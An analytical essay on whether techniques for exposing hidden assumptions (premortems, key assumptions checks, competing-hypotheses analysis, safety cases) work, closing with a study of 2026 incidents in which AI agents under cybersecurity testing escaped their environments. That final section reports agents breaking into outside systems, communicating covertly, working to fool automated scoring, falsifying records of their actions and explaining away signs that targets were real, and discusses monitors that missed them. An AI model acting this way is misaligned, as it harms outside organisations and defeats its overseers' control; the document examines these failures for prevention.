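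Counting every plant instead of every incident would show the difference, with 10 disasters in one group and 50 in the other. The Global Health Security Index studies come closest to this because they include every country with data, whether it did well or badly. Their weakness is that countries' levels of preparedness weren't assigned at random. Likewise, plants that choose to hold audits may have more careful managers or, as with the 50 checked safety programmes, greater risks to begin with.

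## Trials of methods for finding hidden assumptions

Experimenters can avoid the problem of plants choosing their own audits by randomly assigning who uses a method. Researchers have run such trials on several methods meant to expose assumptions. The results they measure fall into five levels. At the lowest level, people list more reasons why a plan might fail. At the second, they become less confident in the plan, and at the third, their judgement becomes more accurate. At the fourth, somebody changes a decision, and at the highest, fewer things go wrong.

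Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. The planners of the flooded town could have listed 13 ways for the pumps to fail instead of 10 and still left out the substation. They could have lost confidence in a plan that was sound. They could have correctly predicted that the substation would flood and still not bought a generator, or bought one and put it in the same low yard.

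### What a premortem changes

*Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), by the psychologist Gary Klein, made the premortem popular among managers. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In a military software project that Klein describes, a member who had said nothing until then said the program would run badly on soldiers' laptops. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

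As evidence, Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a review of the research on the method, points out that the experiment measured how many reasons people gave. Those who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* distorts the claim further by telling readers that imagining the event gives them "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which turns an increase in identifying reasons into a probability of predicting outcomes.

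Listing 30% more reasons a plan could fail may do little to help a team find the fatal assumption. If a plan has 100 assumptions that could fail, all equally easy to think of, a team that lists 13 of them instead of 10 raises its chance of including the fatal one from 10% to 13%. The gain is smaller if the fatal assumption is harder to think of than the others, and that difficulty is presumably why nobody had examined it.

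Several trials have measured confidence instead. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, cut their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. But nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so the lower confidence could have been more or less accurate.

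Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who reviewed a university's plan for getting everyone to change their email password after a security breach. The drop was larger among students who imagined complete failure than among those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. The effect size was 0.81, about twice the average for hindsight bias. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in groups, but a trial that small could easily have missed one.

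*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a much larger set of studies, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball play-offs, picked fantasy football teams, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and explained it, while others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame their imagined failures more often on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or revising a prediction, those who had done the premortem were no more likely to take it.

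Blaming outside forces may do little harm in a flood plan, since nobody controls the river, but it would do more harm where the danger lies in the organisation's own habits. If a premortem at NASA in 1985 had listed cold weather but not the managers' practice of accepting damaged O-rings, it would have found only part of the problem.

Koller and Lovallo write that teams hold premortems to reduce risks after deciding to go ahead with a project, so they would not expect a premortem to stop one. On that view, a premortem should be judged by whether the team improves its plan, but the participants in Gandhi and colleagues' studies did not try harder to improve anything either.

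The length of the list can matter too. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing before a real exam. The students' confidence depended on both what they thought of and how easily the thoughts came. Three ways to fail come to mind quickly, but a student who struggles to find a twelfth may conclude that failure is unlikely. A facilitator who insists on a long list could therefore make a team feel safer.

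A trial by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), described in *The premortem*, comes closest to testing whether a premortem finds the assumption that matters. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the risks that the people on that project had missed.

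There could only have been about 20 teams, so the result might have depended on one or two good ones. A manager would also want to know how many other risks the teams raised just as confidently. If a method finds the real flaw along with 40 imaginary ones, the manager still has to work out which is real, as the director of the flooded town would have had to with 40 memos.

### Plans that people try out the same day

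A few trials have measured how well plans worked in practice, which was possible because people carried them out within minutes. Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University had teams drawn from 52 Army cadets complete six timed field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after the usual military review. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated on one approach, without spending more time on planning or on the exercise.

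*Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions* describes a randomised trial that Evain and colleagues published in 2019. Pairs of trainee anaesthetists in France handled simulated emergencies. Some pairs first spent four minutes discussing what to expect, given the information they had, and how to organise themselves. They scored 5 points (11%) higher on clinical performance than the other pairs, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 9.6 points, so the true benefit could be negligible.

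In both cases the people who made the plan also carried it out, while they still remembered the discussion. Neither is true of most disaster plans. Exercise Alice also got officials to think about what could go wrong, but nobody was responsible for the 12 actions it produced, and Covid-19 arrived four years later.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in making such exercises routine. They call them structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning visible and guard against bias. American agencies expanded their use of these techniques after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a 2004 law made them mandatory.

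The technique closest to a scenario audit is the key assumptions check, which the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sets out in four steps. Analysts write down their current judgement. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold. They ask why each premise must be true and when it might not be. Finally, they cut the list to the assumptions essential to the judgement and note what information would undermine each.

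The *Primer* illustrates the method with the sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. During the search, the police were looking for a lone white man in a white van. The snipers were a man and a 17-year-old, both black, in a blue car. The worked example rates the van as only a possibility and the assumption that the sniper was white as likely but not certain, so a check might have led the police to search more widely. But it also rates it as highly likely, from past cases, that the sniper was acting alone. That rating was reasonable, because most such killers do act alone, but the assumption was also false, and the check would have left it among the safest on the list. Even in this example, which was chosen after the arrests, the method finds only some of the false assumptions.

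Nobody seems to have tested the check by itself in a controlled trial of any size. The nearest evidence is a review by the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016). It found that the agencies were using the techniques more and more but did not systematically evaluate them. In a pilot study of 63 finished intelligence reports, those that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest, but some of them did not make their key assumptions clear to the reader.

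Covering more outcomes is a result on the lowest rung of the ladder, and the techniques may not have caused it. Analysts with an open-ended question are probably more likely to choose a structured technique, and their reports would discuss many outcomes anyway. Artner and colleagues suggested controlled experiments under conditions like those inside the agencies. Such experiments would also have to check that people use the techniques, because a third of the 80 analysts surveyed at one American agency said they never did.

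### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Researchers have more thoroughly tested another structured technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Analysts list every possible hypothesis and all the relevant evidence in a grid, with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark whether each piece is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it can't help them choose. They then count only the marks against each hypothesis and treat the one with the fewest as the most likely. Finally, they ask how the conclusion would change if an important piece of evidence or an assumption were wrong, and list future signs that would confirm or overturn it.

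Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. They gave a randomly chosen half of them half a day's training in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. The analysts knew 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. The correct answer was Conda, the most probable tribe at 46%, followed by Dengo at 31%.

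| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Used all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how a changed assumption would affect the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier steps | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
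| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training led far more analysts to question their assumptions, but the trained analysts were no better at finding the right tribe. Neither group got many more than the six or so correct answers expected from guessing. However, with only 25 people in each group, the trial would have missed an improvement from 33% to 50% about three times in four.

Part of the explanation is that the trained analysts mostly left out the population shares. An analyst who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the shares would have thought Acanda and Conda about equally likely, at roughly one in three each, although only one person in 20 was Acanda. ACH has no step for base rates such as these, and the training may have drawn the analysts' attention away from information that half of the untrained group used.

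Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method fully. Only five counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was better because it used all the information. Their trial therefore tests ACH as people use it, which is what an agency paying for the training would want to know, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if analysts followed it exactly.

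The task also contained no hidden assumption to find. The analysts received a complete list of hypotheses and could trust every fact, so the 15 who checked their assumptions could gain nothing by it. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on real problems, where the evidence is ambiguous and sometimes deliberately misleading. They may be right about weighing evidence, but the method could help find false assumptions only on real problems.

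*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave for each tribe. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%, without any training. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel) repeated the test with evidence of varying reliability, and the people using ACH still did no better than a group using no technique.

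Other trials had similar results. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect, and those with ACH training judged the suspect's guilt no differently from students who had only read about cognitive bias. Earlier experiments were too small to support firm conclusions. In one, with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among people with analytic experience, who had shown less of it to begin with.

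### Why adding steps can make judgement worse

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that one of two faults shared by all these techniques is that each pushes in only one direction, although biases come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence. A technique that reduces overconfidence therefore makes people underconfident if they were not overconfident to begin with or had already corrected for it.

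The same objection applies to the premortem, because it lowers confidence whether or not confidence was too high. Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that Canadian intelligence forecasts were, on the whole, too cautious. If a premortem made such analysts even more cautious, their forecasts would become less accurate.

The other fault is noise, where the same person applies the same rule differently from one moment to the next. Breaking a judgement into steps creates more chances for noise. An analyst who gets each of five steps right 80% of the time will get all five right only about a third of the time. The tribe experiment fits this, as only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency could be judged. Across both groups, four of the five who scored consistently chose the right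 tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who scored inconsistently.

A scenario audit would have a similar weakness. Someone has to rate each assumption as safe or doubtful, and two auditors, or the same auditor on different days, may rate it differently. Anyone who adopts the method should at least check how often ratings differ.

### What scenarios do to experts' choices

In scenario planning, people imagine several quite different futures and consider how a plan would fare in each. Its supporters hope this will loosen an expert's attachment to a single forecast. Phadnis and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015) by asking practising experts, instead of students, to judge investments before and after considering them in detailed scenarios.

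Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They favoured an investment more after seeing it do well in a scenario and less after seeing it do badly. They also moved towards more flexible options. Scenarios can therefore change what experts recommend, an effect that most trials of other methods don't measure. Whether the new recommendations were better is unknown, because the results of such investments take decades to appear.

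If experts follow the scenarios they are given, the results of an exercise depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. An exercise based on Britain's 2019 risk assessment, which described a catastrophic influenza pandemic and a tiny outbreak of a new disease, would probably have increased officials' support for stockpiling influenza drugs and reduced their support for quarantine planning. It could then have strengthened the false assumption it was supposed to expose.

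### Training that forecasters could be scored on

Accuracy is easiest to test when many questions get answers quickly. From 2011, the American intelligence agencies' research arm funded a four-year series of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a particular leader leaving office by a given date. The organisers chose some forecasters at random for training that lasted less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to look first at how often similar events had happened, to update their forecasts as news came in and to review old ones. In each of the four years, they were 6% to 11% more accurate than forecasters without training, according to *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) by Chang, Tetlock and colleagues.

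The measure was the Brier score, which is based on the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time averages 0.21, and one who always says 75% and is right 75% of the time averages 0.19. The best result from the training is about as large as the difference between these two averages.

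The gain is modest, but it took few resources and comes from a large randomised test on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. It came from teaching people to use base rates, which ACH leaves out.

The method doesn't carry over easily to disasters. If a flood has a chance of one in 1,000, a forecaster who says 0.1% will get an average score better by only one millionth of a point than a forecaster who says zero, so a tournament would need an enormous number of such questions to tell them apart. Tournament forecasters also answer questions that somebody else has chosen. A good forecaster asked in 2019 about the chance of a coronavirus pandemic might have given a useful answer, but Britain's planners hadn't asked that question.

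### Safety cases in older industries

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation have used them for decades. Preparing a safety case involves much of the same work as an audit, because the operator has to state what the claim of safety depends on, and a regulator or adviser can then challenge it.

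Safety cases became compulsory for British offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended them, and regulations followed in 1992. Their effect is hard to isolate because the rule applied to every platform, leaving no comparison group, and because responsibility for offshore safety moved to a different regulator at about the same time. A before-and-after comparison would also start from one of the worst accidents in the industry's history, so the following years would probably have looked better even if nothing had changed.

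The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson reviewed the literature on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and found that most papers offered opinions or explained how to write a safety case, with little evidence on whether safety cases work. She also warned that people assigned to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, which is the confirmation bias that Heuer wanted to remove.

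The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". A safety case should expose unexamined assumptions, but he concluded that the people preparing this one had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the exercise as paperwork to confirm this.

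Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That judgement is open to hindsight bias because he knew where the fire had started. Hindsight does not affect his finding that the safety case left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, since anyone who read it in 2005 could have counted them. However, nobody has counted how many equally careless safety cases cover aircraft that are still flying.

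### Where the evidence stops

The table places each study by the highest rung of the ladder on which it has a result.

| Highest result measured | Study | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| More reasons or risks | Mitchell and colleagues | About 30% more reasons |
| More reasons or risks | Gallop and Bischoff | More creative and plausible risks, including ones that came true |
| More reasons or risks | Artner and colleagues | Wider range of outcomes, not a randomised comparison |
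| Lower confidence | Veinott and colleagues, Keysor and colleagues, Sanna and Schwarz | Confidence falls, though perhaps not if the list is long |
| Better judgement | Dhami and colleagues, Mandel and colleagues, Karvetski and Mandel, Maegherman and colleagues | No gain from ACH |
| Better judgement | Lehner and colleagues | Less confirmation bias, in novices only |
| Better judgement | Chang, Tetlock and colleagues | 6% to 11% better forecasts |
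| Changed decision | Gandhi and colleagues | No extra effort to improve the result |
| Changed decision | Phadnis and colleagues | Preferences follow the scenario and favour flexibility |
| Fewer bad outcomes | Army cadets | Fewer fouls |
| Fewer bad outcomes | Evain and colleagues | Better performance in simulated emergencies |
| Fewer bad outcomes | Safety cases | No controlled comparison |

No method has results at every level. The premortem has been tested at most levels, but with different people and tasks each time. In the largest trial, it did not lead people to act. The gains in actual performance come from tasks in which the same small team planned and acted within the hour.

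### Whether insight can be scored

Many practitioners think that accuracy is the wrong test of these methods. An analyst may do no better than anyone else on 100 tribe puzzles and still, once in a career, ask the question that changes a plan. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) warns against expecting one approach to suit every problem, so a method that does poorly on one puzzle should not be ruled out for other problems. A good question may also succeed without leaving a record, as with the clerk who compared the two maps.

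But advocates of the techniques also make claims that a trial can check. Gustafson writes in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that key assumptions checks, ACH and similar methods exist "precisely to mitigate" biases such as clinging to a first estimate. Heuer and Randolph Pherson claim in their handbook, excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), that the steps typically generate more new ideas than any unstructured group process. Even if true, this may not mean much, because a meta-analysis cited by Keysor and colleagues found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone. If an agency adopts a method because it reduces bias, a trial showing no reduction is relevant.

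Experimenters can measure at least part of a team's insight by planting flaws in a plan, asking the team to review it, and counting both the flaws it finds and the sound assumptions it wrongly flags. Gallop and Bischoff did something close to the first of these counts. Because the experimenter has already thought of every planted flaw, the test can't show whether a team would catch the false belief behind one of Downer's epistemic accidents, which all the experts share.

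### Proposals and tests from 2026

Recent proposals have had little testing. Janssen's *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) describes a procedure in which an independent team lists the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy and grades the evidence for each one, from "documented" to "contradicted" or "unknown". Janssen says that nobody has tested the procedure yet and asks for comparisons with premortems and ordinary audits.

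One of the four tests he suggests is to apply the procedure to AI projects that failed or caused controversy, and see whether it would have revealed the crucial assumptions before approval. That test would invite hindsight bias and choose cases by their outcome. Two of his other tests avoid these problems. In one, boards could review the same strategy with and without the procedure. In the other, independent reviewers could grade the same assumptions to see how often they agree, which would reveal the kind of inconsistency that Dhami and colleagues found among analysts using ACH.

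Language models make it easy to list assumptions, but a team that uses one to rank them is relying on its judgement. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) covers five biases known from research on people, including hindsight bias and base-rate neglect, with 1,440 trials on hindsight alone. Asking models for several estimates did not reduce the biases uniformly, so a team cannot assume that a remedy for one will work for the others.

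A model could probably list 200 assumptions behind the town's flood plan in a minute, and "the substation stays dry" might well be one of them, but someone would still have to decide which to check first.

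## The AI test-containment failures of 2026 and what was known beforehand

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic, a rival developer, announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Both companies published dated accounts within weeks. The four questions about Pearl Harbor, September 11 and Challenger apply here too.

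To learn which safeguards a new model needs before release, AI companies test how well it can hack. They run these tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that they can measure the model's full ability. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers outside it. Both companies wrongly assumed that their test environments were sealed.

### What OpenAI saw before the intrusion

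The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report the company published with it on 26 August. Agents are copies of a model that use a computer to carry out tasks by themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents with internet access that they were not allowed to have | The company's accounts mention no action |
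| 27 June | An automated alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | An automated alert about unusual activity | Investigated, and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day |

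As with Challenger, the people who decided to continue the tests did not know what others in the organisation already knew. The responders of 27 June had found that agents in the test were exchanging messages, which nobody had meant them to be able to do, and the team in May had seen something similar. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the compromise of 5 July did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. They repaired the server and restarted the tests.

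Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's shorter account, published the same day, uses "should have" in the same sentence, which admits a mistake rather than only the possibility of responding sooner. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim than either, although the article quotes the milder wording. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI did respond on 5 July, six days before the intrusion,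 and its repairs did not stop the agents.

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning and flagged misbehaviour. It ran this monitor on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

That estimate probably benefits from hindsight. For its investigation, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring to catch more of the behaviour seen in this incident. If the current monitor includes those adjustments, it was tested on the same incident it had been adjusted to detect. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same weeks. And a day's notice would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The run continued after the alert of 27 June, which came two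 weeks before the intrusion.

### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April.

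All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because the two firms had misunderstood each other. This was an unexamined assumption in the strict sense, since neither firm had checked whether the model had access, just as the town never compared its two maps.

Even at a rate of one in 23,500, an incident was likely over 141,006 runs. If every run independently had that chance of an incident, the probability of completing them all without one would be about 0.25%. Four of the six runs with incidents used the same scenario and reached the same organisation, so it may be fairer to count three events, but the probability of no incident would still be only about 5%.

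The figure does not show how dangerous a run was once the environment was open, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open environment. If 1,400 did, about one in 230 of them led to an intrusion.

The transcripts had been on file since April, and anyone who had read them would have seen the problem. In all four runs that reached the same organisation, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning. In another run, the model wrote that publishing a malicious program would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then concluded that the internet was not real.

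Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more than half the time. The July review succeeded because it covered every run and the reviewers knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

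Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. That criticism depends little on hindsight, since the number of layers was knowable in March.

Anthropic's account of the company-wide security drive it began in early April is useful to anyone planning an audit. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams cut back access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. The drive dealt mainly with attackers getting into Anthropic's systems and with agents working inside them. It was large and serious, and it overlapped with the incidents, but it didn't cover the area where the fault was. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company writes, above all those run by outside firms.

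Anthropic's checks of its own systems after July did not find the fault either. They did find other misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases harmed an outside system. These near misses might have stayed unknown without OpenAI's announcement.

### What was already in print

Some of the danger was public before July. In May, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and others had tried to cover their tracks.

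METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. This is the closest thing to a written forecast of the July incident, in which agents at OpenAI worked together for days before anybody responsible understood what they were doing. OpenAI had taken part in the study, so it almost certainly knew of the finding.

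However, METR was judging what agents were able and inclined to do, and did not predict an attack by a given date. OpenAI could not have determined from a finding about four companies which of its tests to worry about. Like any collection of failures, the list of 44 incidents does not show how many tasks agents completed without misbehaving.

A general warning can still justify a general precaution. A manager who read the report in May could not have guessed that Hugging Face would be the target, but could have asked whether someone was monitoring every test.

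Anthropic's publications are harder to count as warnings. The company attributes the incidents partly to two faults in its models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that the systems it has reached are real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It says it had described both in earlier system cards, the documents that report a model's test results and risks. But the incidents also required an open internet connection, which Anthropic and Irregular did not know about, so no system card could have mentioned it.

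A model can behave this way even when it has correct information about its environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of the same Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. An auditor who checked only whether environments were sealed would have missed that danger.

Once the incident was public, commentators disagreed about whether it was new. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, 24 July 2026). Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* says that "in some sense, this isn't new or surprising", because AI models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. Both facts were known before July, but the post combined them after the result was known. METR's finding from May is better evidence of foresight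 because METR published it before anyone knew about the July intrusion.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read documents. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI published an account of problems with one of its internal models. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi remarks that this account "hits different now". Fischhoff found the same effect in students who knew how a story ended. The account appeared a week after the intrusion, so it could not have warned of it.

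### What an expert had expected

The July incident surprised Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the people who knew the published record best, which suggests that the record had not made the incident foreseeable in detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the three spent at OpenAI studying the agents. Afterwards, Cotra listed five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation started.

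The investigators found about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. The investigators also found more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week, whereas she had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled account of something ordinary.

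Cotra had also thought that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. But they had already found a way to produce the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, this was pointless because its own scoring did not include the check that the agents were trying to get past.

Cotra's last two surprises were that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others and that many worked on ways to falsify the record of what they had done. METR's report in May had already described agents trying to cover their tracks, but she had not seen sophisticated attempts.

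Her list is rare evidence because experts seldom publish their mistaken expectations. People tend to remember having expected an outcome even when they didn't, so the five surprises she admits to are probably real.

The list is limited evidence of foresight. Cotra formed these expectations after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so they concern the details of a known event and do not show how likely she would have thought such an event in June. She also wrote them down after the investigation, in an article arguing that the incident was a major warning, and her surprise supports that argument.

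On this evidence, the type of event was foreseeable by May, but its scale was not. Knowing the type may have been enough for a company to decide whether to monitor its tests. Scale mattered more in deciding how strong its defences had to be, because a safeguard that can cope with three agents acting separately may fail against hundreds that share what they learn.

Cotra also predicted in late August that advanced agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden and lasting deployment inside an AI company. That period ends at the end of February 2027, but the prediction will be hard to score because agents could have this ability without anyone seeing them use it.

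### A plain warning

The strongest evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning is a set of emails. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, says two employees wrote to top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

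These emails resemble the pump engineer's memos. They predate the event, and reporters have seen them. They describe a specific gap, the lack of monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors had not covered the tests involved. The reported reply was about the schedule and included no argument that the monitoring was good enough. The remedy also seems affordable, since the company already had the monitoring software and used it elsewhere.

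OpenAI disputes the implication. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI takes every security report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He also accepted that it needed to improve faster.

The alert of 27 June supports the same reading more strongly than the emails do, because it concerned an actual event. Responders traced it to a particular test and correctly worked out what the agents were doing. Like the memo that names a component and gives measurements, it was a specific signal with a diagnosis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. "Failed to act" fits 27 June, and "missed" fits late May, when the people who saw the problem apparently did not tell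 the leaders who later needed to know.

By 5 July the assumption that the environment was sealed had failed at least once, and OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server. It had tested the environment beforehand and trusted the result. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, in which a well-founded belief turns out to be false, might excuse that trust in April, but not in July. When OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, it relied on a new assumption, that the repairs had closed every way out. Whether that was true would have been an obvious question for a scenario audit on 6 July, and raising it would have taken no imagination.

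### One alarm among many

The alarm looks less obvious beside the other alerts that staff were receiving. OpenAI had told the agents in the test to hack, so signs of hacking were expected and an alert about suspicious behaviour meant less. When responders traced the alert to the test, they may have honestly but mistakenly thought they had found an innocent cause.

OpenAI also classified such events differently at the time. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the intrusion "primarily as a security issue", and only later traced it to how its models pursued hard tasks. Engineers who find a security fault normally repair it and carry on, which is roughly what OpenAI did on 5 July.

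Executives had also heard concerns about security. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff had raised them since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. But those concerns were about outsiders, including foreign governments, obtaining information about OpenAI's technology, which is almost the reverse of a model getting out. Heeding such a warning might not have helped, since Anthropic did a great deal to keep intruders out in its spring drive and still left the tests uncovered.

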